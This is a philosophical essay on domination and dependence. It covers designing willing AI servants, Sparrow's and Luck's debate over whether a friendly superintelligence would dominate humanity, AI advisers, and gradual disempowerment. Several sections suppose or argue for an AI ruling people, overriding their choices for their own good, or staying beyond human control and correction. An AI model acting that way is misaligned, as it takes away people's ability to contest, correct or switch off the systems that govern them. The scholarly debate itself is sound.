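Agreeing to a relationship also doesn't mean agreeing to every power that comes with it. Mill compared husband and wife to lord and vassal, but said the wife owed more unlimited obedience. Harriet Taylor wanted to marry Mill, but English law would give him powers over her that she had not asked for and he could not legally renounce. Before they married in 1851, he signed a statement objecting to those powers and promising never to use them.

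### Creating willing servants

A slave owner like Auld tries to shape a mind that already exists. Several philosophers have asked whether it would be wrong to create a being, such as an artificial intelligence, that wants to serve from the start. They assume such a being would have moral status, meaning it would matter for its own sake. Many people doubt that current AI systems have moral status. If a system has no interests that matter morally, nobody can wrong it by putting it to work.

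In *Designing People to Serve*, Petersen (2011) imagines a machine that makes people to order. One button combines a couple's DNA to produce an ordinary baby, which seems no worse than in vitro fertilization. Other buttons produce people who especially enjoy mathematics, who love making others happy, or who love doing laundry. Petersen thinks it is surprisingly hard to find a principled reason against pressing even the laundry button.

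Petersen considers the objection that the designer takes away the servant's freedom. He argues that natural selection might one day produce a person with the same desires, identical down to the last molecule, and that if that person would be free, so is the designed one. He also denies that we would be using a servant designed to love doing laundry merely as a means, since she is pursuing her own ends. He adds that we would have to let her stop if she reasoned her way out of her love of laundry, and that we would owe her dirty clothes to wash even if people stopped wearing clothes.

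It is also unclear who would have a complaint. If the designer had pressed the button for a sculptor instead, the launderer would not have existed, so creating her did not make her worse off. Petersen concedes that it might be wrong to create the launderer instead of a sculptor with a better life, but he sees nothing wrong with creating both.

Bales (2024), in *Against Willing Servitude*, argues that creating willing servants would impair their autonomy, even if they were happy, not forced to serve, and free to leave at any time. He objects partly to the content of their desires. An AI servant vacuums because a human wants a clean room, and everything else it wants depends on someone else's wishes in the same way, whereas even the deferential wife has a few wishes of her own. Bales also objects to the origin of the servants' desires, because the designers chose them for their own benefit.

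He argues that origins matter by using Alfred Mele's story of a dean who hypnotizes Beth, an easygoing academic, until she is as industrious as her colleague Ann. The two now think alike, but only Ann seems to govern herself. Petersen can reply that the dean overrode Beth's existing values, while a new being has none to override. The story would then leave open whether being designed affects autonomy, though it shows that a person's history can.

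Petersen and Bales disagree partly because they imagine different servants. Petersen's launderer might enjoy Shakespeare on her days off, and she can resist her craving for laundry as Gandhi resisted his for food. Bales's servants want nothing unrelated to their service and can't give up the desire to serve. Bales's objection to derivative desires is strong against an AI that wants whatever its owner wants, but weaker against one that simply loves folding sheets. To object to the second AI, he has to appeal to its origins and say that it lacks some autonomy its naturally evolved twin would have.

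That is easier to believe if the fault lies in what the designers did rather than in how the servant turned out. Chomanski (2023), in *Should the State Prohibit the Production of Artificial Persons?*, mentions his earlier argument that designing willing servants shows a manipulative attitude. This objection applies even if the servants are no worse off, but it leaves open whether they have a personal complaint or the designers have merely behaved badly.

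Bales argues that designers can wrong a servant without making it worse off. His example is a husband who changes his wife's restaurant order to something healthier while she is in the restroom. But the husband overrules a choice his wife had already made, and the servant had made none. A closer example, which Bales takes from Gregory Kavka, is a couple who have a child only to sell it into slavery. They seem to act wrongly even if the child would rather be a slave than never have existed. However, Bales's servants can leave their owners and the child presumably can't, so our horror at the sale may not carry over to the servants.

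Petersen sometimes still feels that something is "ethically fishy" about the buttons he defends, and Bales worries that he may be projecting human needs onto AI.

Chomanski argues that even if creating willing servants is wrong, it should not generally be a crime, with a possible exception for extremely servile ones. He compares the designer to a professor who wants a student to continue his work, so he conceals from her that she could do equally well in law or journalism. The professor acts wrongly, but locking him up would be excessive. The comparison is imperfect because the designer has more control than the professor. The student can still find out about journalism, but the designer decides what the servant will care about even if it learns of other options. Short of punishing the practice, the law could refuse to help anyone keep a servant who has decided to leave, which is how Mill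 wanted it to treat people who sell themselves into slavery.

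## Whether a god, an alien or an AI could wrong people by ruling them well

An AI that people design to serve them may rule them instead. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, said that once computers got control, people might never get it back. He added, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that even this outcome would be a disaster, because people would have lost their freedom.

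Non-human rulers help test objections to kind rule because they may lack the human weaknesses that make a kind master hard to believe in. A perfectly good god can't turn cruel, and engineers might try to build an AI that can't. If such a ruler still wrongs people, or somebody wrongs them by putting it in charge, the risk of cruelty can't be the whole explanation of the wrong.

### Sparrow's argument

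Sparrow assumes for the sake of argument that people may build a superintelligence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain of interest. Many people who worry about such a machine ask how to make it friendly, meaning that it would go on taking account of human interests. Sparrow calls this the problem of ensuring that AI does not eat us, and he thinks that solving it would not be enough. His argument has four steps:

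1. An agent dominates people if it can interfere in their choices at will, whether or not it does so.
2. A superintelligence could interfere in anyone's choices, and it could defeat any attempt to stop it.
3. So a superintelligence would dominate people, and make them unfree, however friendly it was.
4. So people have a strong reason not to create one.

Sparrow takes the first step of his argument from Pettit and the second from the researchers he is criticizing, who want to make AI friendly because they doubt that anyone could control it by force. Someone who thinks that people could keep a reliable off switch can reject the second step, and then the argument no longer shows whether people would be free.

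Sparrow considers three ways an AI's friendliness might prevent domination. One is that the AI would interfere with people only when doing so was in their interests. Suppose it bans motorcycles because riders die young. The riders may live longer, but they can't make the AI reconsider, and Sparrow says a benevolent dictator is still a dictator. Following Pettit, he thinks power is compatible with freedom only if the people subject to it can effectively contest how it is used.

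Another proposal is that people would decide what they wanted and the AI would then work out how to achieve it, much as civil servants carry out a parliament's decisions. Sparrow sees some merit in this, because people can use AI as a tool. But he says that a government's power must be "hostage to reason". Its officials must listen to citizens, and citizens must also be able to stop them, as a last resort by overthrowing them. Even if an AI held a referendum every week and obeyed every result, people would still depend on its willingness to keep obeying.

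Perhaps better institutions could provide the missing check. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, tests this idea on a superintelligence with a narrow legal mandate, such as verifying that countries comply with treaties. Elected governments keep all other powers, may suspend or end the AI's role, and must renew its mandate regularly.

Rost compares this arrangement with a central bank. Legislators may find a bank's reasoning hard to follow, but they can still question its governor and appoint someone else, so the other checks still work when one is weak. With a superintelligence, all the checks depend on whether people can judge how well it is doing. If they can't, they won't know which questions to ask or when to suspend it, so all the checks fail at once. Rost concludes that dealing with domination by a permanently superior mind requires new political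 theory instead of better institutions.

This supports Sparrow, but only for a single system. Rost grants that several superintelligences with different goals might keep each other in check. People would then be safer, but they would resemble Simpson's slave with three masters, who is safe only as long as enough of the masters refuse to attack him.

### An AI that could never want to hurt anyone

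The last proposal is to build an AI that is guaranteed never to want to act against people. Sparrow admits that this pushes republican ideas about liberty, and our understanding of free will and possibility, "to their limits". He still thinks people would be unfree, because the AI could eat them if it wanted to. He says they would keep their freedom under an AI that *could not* act against their interests, presumably because its design made it impossible for it ever to want to.

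Sparrow therefore distinguishes an AI that will never want to hurt people from one that can't want to. The distinction is familiar in people, since a man who has always been honest could still give in to temptation. The distinction is much harder to draw for a machine whose motives engineers have fixed, because whatever guarantees that it will never want to hurt people may also make it incapable of wanting to.

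Sparrow's test is whether the AI could eat people if it wanted to. This doesn't distinguish the two cases, because an AI that can't want to eat people might still be strong enough to do it. If passing this test is enough for domination, then the design he says would preserve freedom doesn't preserve it either.

Pettit's exception for a master who can't make himself interfere suggests a better test. By that test, an AI that can't want to interfere doesn't dominate people, even though it is stronger than they are.

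An AI that could never harm people might still interfere with them, for example by banning motorcycles for the riders' own good. To satisfy Pettit, its designers would have to make it unable to interfere without people's permission, which is a more demanding aim than making it friendly.

Sparrow is also unsure whether a being whose fixed motives rule out certain desires is really an agent, and so whether it is intelligent. This doubt is weak, because most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun and they are still agents. He also doubts that anyone could impose such limits on a superintelligence. And if its fixed idea of people's interests differed from their own, they could not correct it. Bostrom's example is an AI that is built to make paperclips and uses human beings as raw material.

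These last two doubts are good reasons not to attempt the project, but they concern the risk of failure. To establish that even the best outcome would be bad, Sparrow needs to show that people would be unfree if the project succeeded, and these doubts don't show that.

### Luck's parallel argument about God

Luck explains why the best outcome matters by comparing the decision to build a superintelligence with the decision to board a plane. People fly although planes sometimes crash, because they will probably arrive safely. If the best they could hope for was a hijacking in which everyone eventually got off alive, they would stay at home without asking about the odds. If Sparrow is right about friendly AI, people can make up their minds just as quickly. (This assumes that staying at home is safe. Someone with a fatal disease that only a superintelligence could cure might board anyway.)

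In *Freedom, AI and God*, Luck (2024) doubts that Sparrow is right, because the same reasoning would show that people should want God not to exist. The philosopher Richard Swinburne describes God as all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free. Swinburne thinks such a being must also be perfectly good, since God knows which action is best and no irrational influence can stop him from choosing it. But God could still interfere in anyone's life, and nobody could prevent him.

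Sparrow's answers about AI apply to God as well. Even if God interferes only for people's good, they have no control over his interference. Even if he asks for their views before acting, they can't remove him from power for ignoring them. The answers also apply to a god who has left the universe alone since making it, because he could still intervene at any time.

Luck makes a similar point about aliens so advanced that they could interfere with human beings whenever they liked, and so wise and kind that they would do so only when it was right. Luck finds it suspect to hope that there are no such aliens.

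Sparrow could answer that people can object to domination without wishing the dominator did not exist. A slave may want her master to lose his power over her without wanting him never to have been born. In the same way, human beings could be glad the aliens exist and hope they stay too far away to interfere. On Pettit's view, aliens who have never heard of human beings don't dominate them anyway, because a dominator has to know about his power. This answer works for aliens but not for God, who can't move away or become weaker. It may also fail for a superintelligence whose power comes from its intelligence.

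Another possible answer is that God's power isn't arbitrary, because his nature might force him to track people's interests. That would be enough on Pettit's early view, but not on Pettit's recent view, which Luck uses, because nobody controls God. Sparrow could therefore exempt God by returning to the early view and counting God's nature as enough of a constraint. But then he would also have to exempt an AI whose nature made it equally reliable at tracking people's interests.

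Sparrow could also say that his practical conclusion doesn't carry over to religion, because people can decide not to build an AI but can't decide whether there is a God. That is true, but Luck's argument is about what people should want, and people can want things that they can't bring about.

### Wanting God not to exist

The simplest answer for Sparrow is to accept Luck's conclusion. The philosopher Thomas Nagel, an atheist, wrote in *The Last Word*, "I hope there is no God!" and "I don't want the universe to be like that". He guessed that many people share this "cosmic authority problem", as quoted on the website Strange Notions.

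In *Should We Want God to Exist?* (2011), Kahane gave the name "anti-theism" to the view that we should want God not to exist. It differs from atheism because someone can believe in God and wish that belief were false. It also differs from the argument that there is too much evil in the world for God to exist. Anti-theists can grant that God exists and is perfectly good, and still think the universe would be better without him.

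Some philosophers reply that this is incoherent, because a perfectly good God would allow something bad only if it was necessary for a greater good or to prevent a worse evil. So if his existence had drawbacks, something more valuable would always outweigh them. Kahane argues in *Is Anti-Theism Incoherent?* that this reasoning depends on an ambiguity. One reason to doubt it is that a principle about what God would allow covers only things he could prevent, and he presumably can't prevent his own existence or whatever comes with it.

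Anti-theists still need to say what the drawbacks are. Christopher Hitchens, the journalist and critic of religion, listed some in a 2008 debate with his brother Peter. *He sees you when you're sleeping* (2018) quotes him comparing God's rule to a "celestial North Korea", with total surveillance, convictions for thought crime and something even worse after death. The post, written by someone who prefers that God exist, rejects Hitchens's talk of masters and slaves but agrees that a God who knows people's thoughts leaves them no privacy.

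Much of Hitchens's list involves suffering, so it is little help in judging a ruler who never hurts anyone. His complaint about privacy is more useful, because people can lose privacy without feeling it. Such a loss resembles the undetected nap in a stranger's bed, except that the intruder chose to enter. If God knows everything by nature, he does nothing to find out what people are thinking, so his knowledge could be a drawback for them without being a wrong.

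Another possible drawback is a loss of meaning. In *Personal Anti-Theism and the Meaningful Life Argument*, Penner considers a person whose life seems meaningful to her because of goods she couldn't have if God existed. If complete independence were one of those goods, it might be rational for her to prefer that there be no God. Penner ultimately rejects this argument.

*Should We Want God Not to Exist?*, by Luck and Ellerby, defends hoping that God does not exist, whereas Luck's reply to Sparrow is meant to help people who hope that he does. Many religious people welcome the dependence on a perfect ruler that troubles Nagel. Luck's parallel is therefore an effective challenge to republicans who want God to exist, but it gives Nagel no reason to disagree with Sparrow.

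### Two futures

Luck also makes an argument that doesn't depend on religion, by comparing two futures in which human beings build a friendly superintelligence and use it to transform themselves. In both, they become decadent and fearful and decide to attack every alien civilization that has a superintelligence or might soon build one. In one future, the AI can't act against human interests, and humanity destroys or dominates all other sentient life. In the other, the AI can act against human interests when appropriate, and it stops the attack.

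Luck concludes that the future in which the AI stops the attack is better, even though the AI dominates human beings in it. If so, people should want optimal rather than maximal freedom. They would be as free as possible under a ruler that could still interfere when interfering was right. Such a ruler would let a parent scold a child a little too harshly but would stop a parent from burning the child with a cigarette.

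Sparrow could agree about which future is better. He doesn't deny that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become AI's pets, but he thinks they should see this as a threat instead of a promise. A patient may be right to have her leg amputated even though losing it is bad for her. Luck goes further and claims that if rule by the right kind of friendly AI is bad, this isn't because it leaves people less free. The two futures don't support that claim. Luck also says that the benefits of interfering have to outweigh the loss of freedom, which implies that losing freedom is bad even under a good ruler.

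A republican who cares about everyone's freedom can also prefer the future in which the AI stops the attack. The other future contains far more domination, because humanity rules or destroys everyone else in the galaxy. So the example gives republicans no reason to care less about domination, as long as they count the aliens' freedom too.

Luck does not discuss the possibility that human beings, while still sensible, could authorize the AI to stop wars of conquest and nothing else, and decide in advance how they could withdraw this permission. The AI would then be like the friend who holds the key to a drinker's alcohol cabinet, interfering with people only on their own terms. Luck could reply that the corrupted humans would withdraw the permission just before they attacked. A long notice period would make that harder. Making the permission permanent would protect the aliens better, but human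 beings would then no longer control the AI.

Even so, stopping a massacre requires much less power than Sparrow's superintelligence has. Luck's example justifies at most a power to prevent atrocities, not a power over where people live or whom they marry.

### Whether a machine can be a master

Sparrow and Luck both assume that an AI could dominate people in the way a human master does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on domination, the standard republican view is that only agents can dominate. Pettit counts a system as an agent if it can reliably achieve a goal in varying circumstances by acting on its representations of them. This definition doesn't require feelings or a human body, so an AI that makes plans and adjusts them could be an agent.

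To dominate people, an AI would also have to know that it has power over them. Suppose a program controls a dam but has no information about the village below it. The program could flood the village, but it doesn't dominate the villagers. The engineer who gives it instructions might dominate them.

Kolodny thinks people could not be an AI's inferiors, because only natural persons can stand above or below each other. He grants that being subject to "alien power", meaning the power of another will, may be objectionable, but he finds inferiority more clearly so. On his theory, people ruled by an AI might have a stronger complaint about other people than about the AI. If a few engineers or officials decided who could speak to it, they could become everyone else's superiors.

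Under some definitions of domination, benevolent rulers don't dominate anyone. *Beneficent Intelligence* (2023) describes domination as using one's power to shape another person's conduct for one's own ends, without regard for that person as "a subject of their own life". A superintelligence that helped people pursue their own plans would not dominate them in this sense. But this definition covers only how power is used, so it doesn't settle whether people have a complaint about power that an agent holds over them but never uses.

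In a paper discussed in Hamilton's *Digital Domination* (2025), Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram argue that government by algorithm could reduce domination because algorithms have no will. They add that an algorithm leaves officials less discretion, and that hunger or a bad mood can't make its decisions harsher. But they think this works only under the right conditions. For instance, if a bank uses an algorithm to decide who gets a loan, citizens need enough influence over the bank's officials to challenge the decisions. Otherwise the algorithm may carry out the will of the people who made it.

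Some warehouse workers already face a version of this problem. Software sets their workloads, cuts their hours if they miss its targets and can dismiss them, usually with no way to appeal. Republican theorists usually answer, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry explains, that agents dominate people *through* systems. On this view, the workers' master is the company that owns the software and could change its rules.

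Hamilton describes social media in a similar way, although he sometimes writes as if the algorithms themselves were the masters. In one of his examples, a man shops for an engagement ring in a private browser window so that advertisements on other devices won't spoil the surprise. Hamilton says the advertising algorithm dominates this man. But he also says that interference is unjust only if it is a more or less intentional attempt to worsen someone's choices, and nobody in the example is trying to spoil the surprise.

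His examples of company decisions are stronger. When Victor Miller used ChatGPT to create a chatbot candidate for mayor, OpenAI cut off his access and ended the campaign. Hamilton thinks the decision may have been reasonable, but it meant that a company voters could not hold to account took a possible candidate off the ballot. He also argues that people can't escape such power by closing their accounts. They might have to stop using the internet even for work, and they would still live under politicians whom other users had elected.

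Maas claims in *Making Sense of Digital Domination* that people in digital societies increasingly depend even on AI systems that seem more innocent than social media for the basic liberties they need to take part as equals. If that is right, someone could be under the power of whoever controls these systems without ever opening a social media account.

It also matters whose will, if anyone's, directs a superintelligence. If it does what its owners tell it, the owners rule everyone, and Hare's warning that power corrupts human masters applies to them. If it has no will and its owners have lost control of it, nobody dominates anyone. It would be a hazard like a volcano, except that somebody built it, and people's complaint would be against the builders.

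### Who would be the wrongdoer

An agent in Pettit's sense may be unable to do wrong. For example, an AI that could make plans but couldn't understand moral reasons might dominate people without wronging them. Harman would say the same of his beings from outer space. People under such a ruler could still object to their situation and blame anyone who had put them in it.

If the ruler does respond to moral reasons, whether it acts wrongly may depend on whether it could give up its power. If being all-powerful is part of God's nature, he can't give up his power, like the reluctant owner whom the law forbids to free his slave. An AI might be able to step down. Rost mentions Cincinnatus, who became dictator of Rome in 458 BC, dealt with a military crisis in sixteen days and then resigned. A superintelligence that could safely resign but stays in power is open to the same objection as a master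 who won't sign the paper that would free his slave.

The AI could reply that people are better off if it stays, appealing to the philosopher Joseph Raz's theory that an authority is legitimate if obeying it helps people do what they already have good reason to do. The theory explains fairly well why a sailor should follow a competent pilot's directions. Rost thinks it is the most promising way to justify rule by AI, but adds that people must be able to judge the ruler's record for themselves. That could be hard under a superintelligence, which might understand the measures of its success better than anyone else and influence the results.

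Knowing what is best also doesn't give anyone the right to command, a point the philosopher David Estlund makes by distinguishing an expert from a boss. A doctor who knows what you should eat still has no right to lock your refrigerator.

The makers of such an AI are easier to blame than the AI itself, because they are human beings who know what they are doing. If they build something that they expect to rule everyone and that nobody could stop, they resemble lawmakers who allow people to own slaves. If the AI turns out to be kind, a defender of the suffering view could object only that its makers took too great a risk. Republicans and Kantians can also object that the makers decided for everyone else.

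Rost reports that prominent researchers have called developing superintelligence without humanity's explicit consent an impermissible imposition. More than 133,000 people have signed a statement from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, that calls for international action to prevent uncontrolled development, which is some evidence that this consent is missing.

Requiring everyone's consent is probably too strict, because a single person could then veto a machine that would save millions of lives, and the people it would have saved could reasonably object to the veto. It doesn't follow that a company may decide by itself. A weaker objection to the requirement is that inventors never ask for everyone's consent. It is weaker because an invention like the printing press didn't put everyone permanently under the power of one agent.

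A majority might instead vote to hand power to the AI. Democracies already delegate decisions to central banks and courts, but they can take that power back. If they could not take it back from the AI, the majority would have given away both their own freedom and other people's, including that of children not yet born. Even Nozick, who would let a person sell himself into slavery, could deny that a person may sell his neighbors. The people who voted for the AI might therefore wrong those who voted against it, even if the AI wronged nobody.

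Perhaps nobody would ever make such a decision. Companies and officials might rely on AI for one task after another, each time for a sensible reason, until people could no longer manage without it or overrule it. It would be hard to say who had handed over power. On Pettit's approach to injustices without a culprit, complaints should go to whoever could still put things right. While people can still limit the AI's power, governments that fail to act are answerable for leaving their citizens under it. Once nobody can, the people most open to blame are those who saw what was happening and could have stopped it.

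## Whether dependence is wrong where nobody dominates

People who rely on AI for one task after another may come to depend on systems that have no will and that nobody controls. Republican theorists could not call this domination, but something might still be wrong with it.

### Depending on things and depending on people

A diver depends on her air tank to stay alive under water. The tank can fail, but it has no will, so it can't refuse her air. If another diver controls the valve, she also depends on that diver.

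In *Emile; Or, On Education* (1762), Rousseau described how he would raise an imaginary boy, Emile. He held that dependence on things comes from nature and does no harm to freedom, whereas dependence on people comes from society and corrupts both master and slave. So he wanted Emile to be restrained by obstacles rather than orders. A child who believes there is no cake left accepts going without, but he resents an adult who has some and won't share it.

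Dependence on things can still be very bad, since a farmer who depends on rain may starve in a drought. It can also be hard to tell dependence on things from dependence on people, as Rousseau's own method shows. Emile's tutor secretly arranges many of the obstacles, so Emile seems to depend on things when he actually depends on the tutor. The boy believes he is doing as he likes while he does what the tutor wants.

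The same problem arises with a powerful artificial system, such as a program that distributes water to the farms in a valley. The farmers depend on another will if a company can rewrite the program or if the program is itself an agent. If the program follows fixed rules that nobody can now change, depending on it is more like depending on the weather.

Rousseau hoped that laws could become as inflexible as the laws of nature, so that nobody would depend on another person's whims, but he also wanted the citizens to make those laws. Fixed rules would give the farmers only part of what he wanted, because they would have no master but still no say over their water.

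### Why needing other people can be blameless

The philosopher Eva Feder Kittay has a daughter, Sesha, whose severe cognitive disabilities mean she will always need care. In *Love's Labor* (1999), Kittay criticizes political philosophers who picture society as an agreement among independent adults, because this leaves out people like Sesha and those who look after them. Alasdair MacIntyre argues in *Dependent Rational Animals* (1999) that people learn to think for themselves only because others cared for them first. He rejects Aristotle's admiration for the great-souled man, who is ashamed to receive help.

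Both make a good case that dependence is neither wrong nor shameful in itself. Kittay adds that a carer's greater power is domination only if she uses it illegitimately and against the interests of the person in her care. A republican will reply that a carer already dominates Sesha if nobody can stop the carer from neglecting her.

In *Child-rearing With Minimal Domination*, Gheaus (2021) accepts the republican point and applies it to parents. Small children can't control anyone's power over them, so she uses Pettit's early standard, which requires only that something make the power track their interests. By this standard, ordinary parents dominate their children. Parents don't have to prove they are competent before raising a child, and many can refuse a vaccination that would benefit the child or stop the child from seeing a beloved nanny.

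Gheaus doesn't think anyone should try to remove all of this power. Parents make many spontaneous decisions, and even good parents sometimes choose an outing they would enjoy over one that would be better for the child. Preventing this would take constant monitoring, which would destroy the intimacy that children need. She concludes that children have an interest in being raised by people with some dominating power, but not in having that power used against them.

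She would therefore keep the power as small as adequate care allows. She mainly objects to the parents' monopoly, which is their right to keep other adults out of the child's life. She suggests compulsory day care and secular "god-parents" with a right to stay in touch with the child. She would also give children more choices as they grow, so a schoolgirl might decide to visit a museum with her teacher on Sunday instead of playing sports with her parents. These reforms would give the state more power over families, which republicans should also worry about, but a child whose parents fail her would have other adults to turn to.

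Parents' power over their children is easier to accept because it is temporary, it prepares the child for independence, and other adults can supervise it. Sesha's case suggests that such power can be acceptable even when it is permanent. Her carers can't make her independent, and nobody blames them for that, because she needs the care and others can check that she gets it. But keeping someone dependent needs a further justification when she could learn to run her own life.

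A permanent non-human guardian of healthy adults would have trouble justifying its position. It would keep control of people who could manage for themselves, and if it were far more capable than they were, nobody could supervise it properly. It would also never depend on anyone in return, whereas people who give care have also received it, and most will need it again. Showing that people were better off than they would be with no help at all would not be enough, because, as Gheaus points out, even very bad parents are better for a child than none.

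### Keeping pets

Sparrow compares life under a friendly superintelligence to being a pet. With actual pets, humans are the powerful species, and philosophers disagree about whether keeping a pet is wrong when the animal is happy.

Cochrane (2009), in *Do animals have an interest in liberty?*, argues that dependence isn't wrong where nobody dominates. He thinks liberty is good in itself for beings who can form an idea of a good life, revise it and pursue it. For others, it is good only as a means to things such as exercise or relief from boredom. Most people can govern themselves in this way. In the film *The Truman Show*, a television company secretly arranges the hero's pleasant life. Cochrane thinks this is bad for him because it stops him from making his own plans. Most animals have desires but, as far as anyone knows, can't ask whether those desires are worth having.

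Cochrane distinguishes breeding and training a horse for show jumping from raising a child solely to be a gymnast. The horse may lose nothing, provided it doesn't suffer, while the child loses the chance to choose another life. He still condemns cramped cages and painful experiments. He also thinks that great apes, whales and dolphins may be able to govern their own lives, so governments should forbid keeping them as a precaution.

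One objection is that animals flourish by living as their species does in the wild. Cochrane replies that this confuses being a good specimen with having a good life. A stag that fights for territory may be a better example of a stag, but if he loses and dies of his wounds, the fight was not good for him.

The legal scholar Gary Francione thinks that owning animals is wrong however well their owners treat them. Holroyd (2024) explains this view by analogy with slavery. If slavery is unjust, protecting the slaves' welfare doesn't make it just, and the same may be true of owning animals. Francione and Anna Charlton argue that people should look after existing pets but breed no more, because pets depend on human beings for everything throughout their lives. They would end the keeping of pets even if every dog could have a loving home.

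Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka reply in *Zoopolis* (2011) that lifelong dependence need not be degrading, citing people with disabilities. They propose to make domesticated animals citizens instead of property. People who know a dog well can often tell where it wants to go and whose company it prefers, and Donaldson and Kymlicka think these choices should count even though the dog can't reflect on them. Francione could answer that breeders deliberately made dogs dependent, which nobody did to Sesha. That is a fair objection to breeding, but it doesn't show that a dependent life is bad.

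Donaldson and Kymlicka also give animals' choices more weight than Cochrane does. *Animals Do Have an Interest in Liberty* goes further, claiming that any being capable of agency has an interest in negative or republican liberty. This is plausible for negative liberty, since a dog on a short chain can't do much of what it wants. It is harder to see why a dog would be better off if an owner who was never going to chain it lost the power to do so.

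Cochrane's argument about people has a similar gap. He says a dog with a loving owner can pursue its desires, whereas a slave with a kindly master can't choose and lead her own life. But in the strictest version of the story, the kind master never interferes, so his slave can make plans and carry them out. The capacity for self-government explains why controlling a person is bad for her in a way that controlling a dog need not be, but it doesn't explain why unused power over her is bad for her, unless governing oneself also means not needing anyone's permission.

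Under Cochrane's test, a superintelligence's greater abilities would not justify treating people as pets, even if it were as far above them as they are above dogs. The test is whether a being can govern itself, and people can still decide how to live when something cleverer exists. Cochrane's argument would protect them less if that ability weakened from lack of use, so it matters whether AI could weaken it.

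### Personal AI advisers

People can lose an ability without losing much freedom. A driver who relies on satellite navigation may forget how to read a map and still go wherever he likes. It would be more serious if he stopped deciding where to go. In *The philosophic turn for AI agents*, Koralus (2025) describes a dilemma: complex decisions may overwhelm people without AI, but if they use it, whoever controls how the choices appear may steer them.

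*Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?* (Lang, 2025) proposes advisers that help people live by their own values. Such an adviser would model both the user as she is and the person she wants to become, and advise her on closing the gap. Suppose a woman who wants to be a vegetarian asks whether to eat the meat her host has cooked. When the adviser reminds her of her aim, she says she no longer has it. She may have changed her mind, or she may be making excuses. If the adviser holds her to her old aim, it could block a real change, but if it always accepts what she says, it would go along with every lapse.

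Lang's solution is "co-reasoning", in which the adviser and the user give each other reasons. The adviser can challenge the user and asks for better reasons when a change is large and sudden, but it doesn't decide for her.

The philosopher Matthieu Queloz replied in *Dropping Anchor in Rough Seas* (2025). Following Judith Shklar, he thinks preventing the abuse of power should come before helping people improve themselves. He doubts that the woman and her adviser would reason as equals, since the adviser could tell her that she "felt differently on these 132 prior occasions" and she could hardly remember them all.

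*Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors* (Lang, 2025) answers that overwhelming evidence ought to be hard to resist. Evidence from thirty friends and relatives, or from her own diary, would be just as hard to resist. The comparison is reasonable if the records are accurate. But she can question her friends separately, and they may disagree, whereas all 132 records come from one system. The records also show what she used to value, which doesn't settle what she should value now.

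Lang adds that a properly personal adviser would take in information only from its user, so outsiders could not use it to manipulate her. He admits that checking whether companies comply is a separate and difficult problem. For a republican it is the main problem, because a company that could secretly alter the adviser has power over her even if it never uses that ability. If nobody could alter the adviser, the republican would no longer have this objection, and she would depend on it much as a diver depends on her tank.

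Queloz also worries that personal advice turns political problems into private ones. An underpaid cleaner who asks how to worry less about money might get help with budgeting when she and her colleagues would do better to form a union. Lang says this depends on her values, and that an adviser could also help a politically minded user. That is true, but someone who has learned to expect little may get advice that suits those low expectations. Lang agrees that preventing domination should come first and that people should be able to contest the norms advisers follow. He refuses to build civic duties into advisers because they would then no longer be personal.

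### Losing influence without a ruler

If millions of people took good private advice and never organized, they could lose influence as a group. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that something similar could happen to all of humanity. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems took over these roles, institutions would have less reason to respond to what people wanted, and strikes would achieve little. Kulveit and colleagues think this could happen without hostile AI or any single dramatic advance.

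This is a forecast, and *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a version in which people lose their jobs and can no longer afford what they need to survive. Anyone who thinks suffering matters can object to that. The case is harder if machines keep everybody fed, housed and entertained, but people no longer influence anything important.

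If the comfortable version involves a wrong, it might be the harm people do to each other. Suppose each of 1,000 townspeople can let an AI system take over her part in running the town. This saves her time worth 10 units but makes the town less responsive, which leaves every resident 0.02 units worse off. Each person gains 9.98 units by handing over her part, whatever the others do. If everyone does this, each gains 10 units and loses 20. No one dominates anyone, but a utilitarian can say that each person acts wrongly, because her choice makes the others lose 19.98 units in total. A hedonist can agree only if the loss of influence eventually makes people's lives less pleasant.

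Dependence also risks suffering, because institutions that no longer need people might stop looking after them. As with the kind master, this objection weakens as the arrangement becomes more reliable. But people who had kept the skills to run things themselves could recover from a failure, so losing those skills makes a failure more dangerous even if it is no more likely.

Governments that could have prevented the loss would be answerable for it even if no one intended it, just as they would be for letting an AI ruler emerge gradually. Kulveit and colleagues say preventing it would require research, regulation and cooperation between countries. If nobody could have foreseen or stopped the loss, it would be bad but not wrong.

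Adults who knowingly give up their influence may have little to complain about, but their children never agreed to it. Gheaus holds that children have an interest in getting the means to become autonomous. Parents and teachers might leave a girl's upbringing to machines that keep her happy but never teach her to make a serious decision. She would grow up contented and ruled by nobody, but unable to run her own life. Unlike Petersen's launderer, she would have existed without this upbringing and could have learned to govern herself. She therefore has a complaint against her parents and teachers, unless a good life consists only in how it feels.
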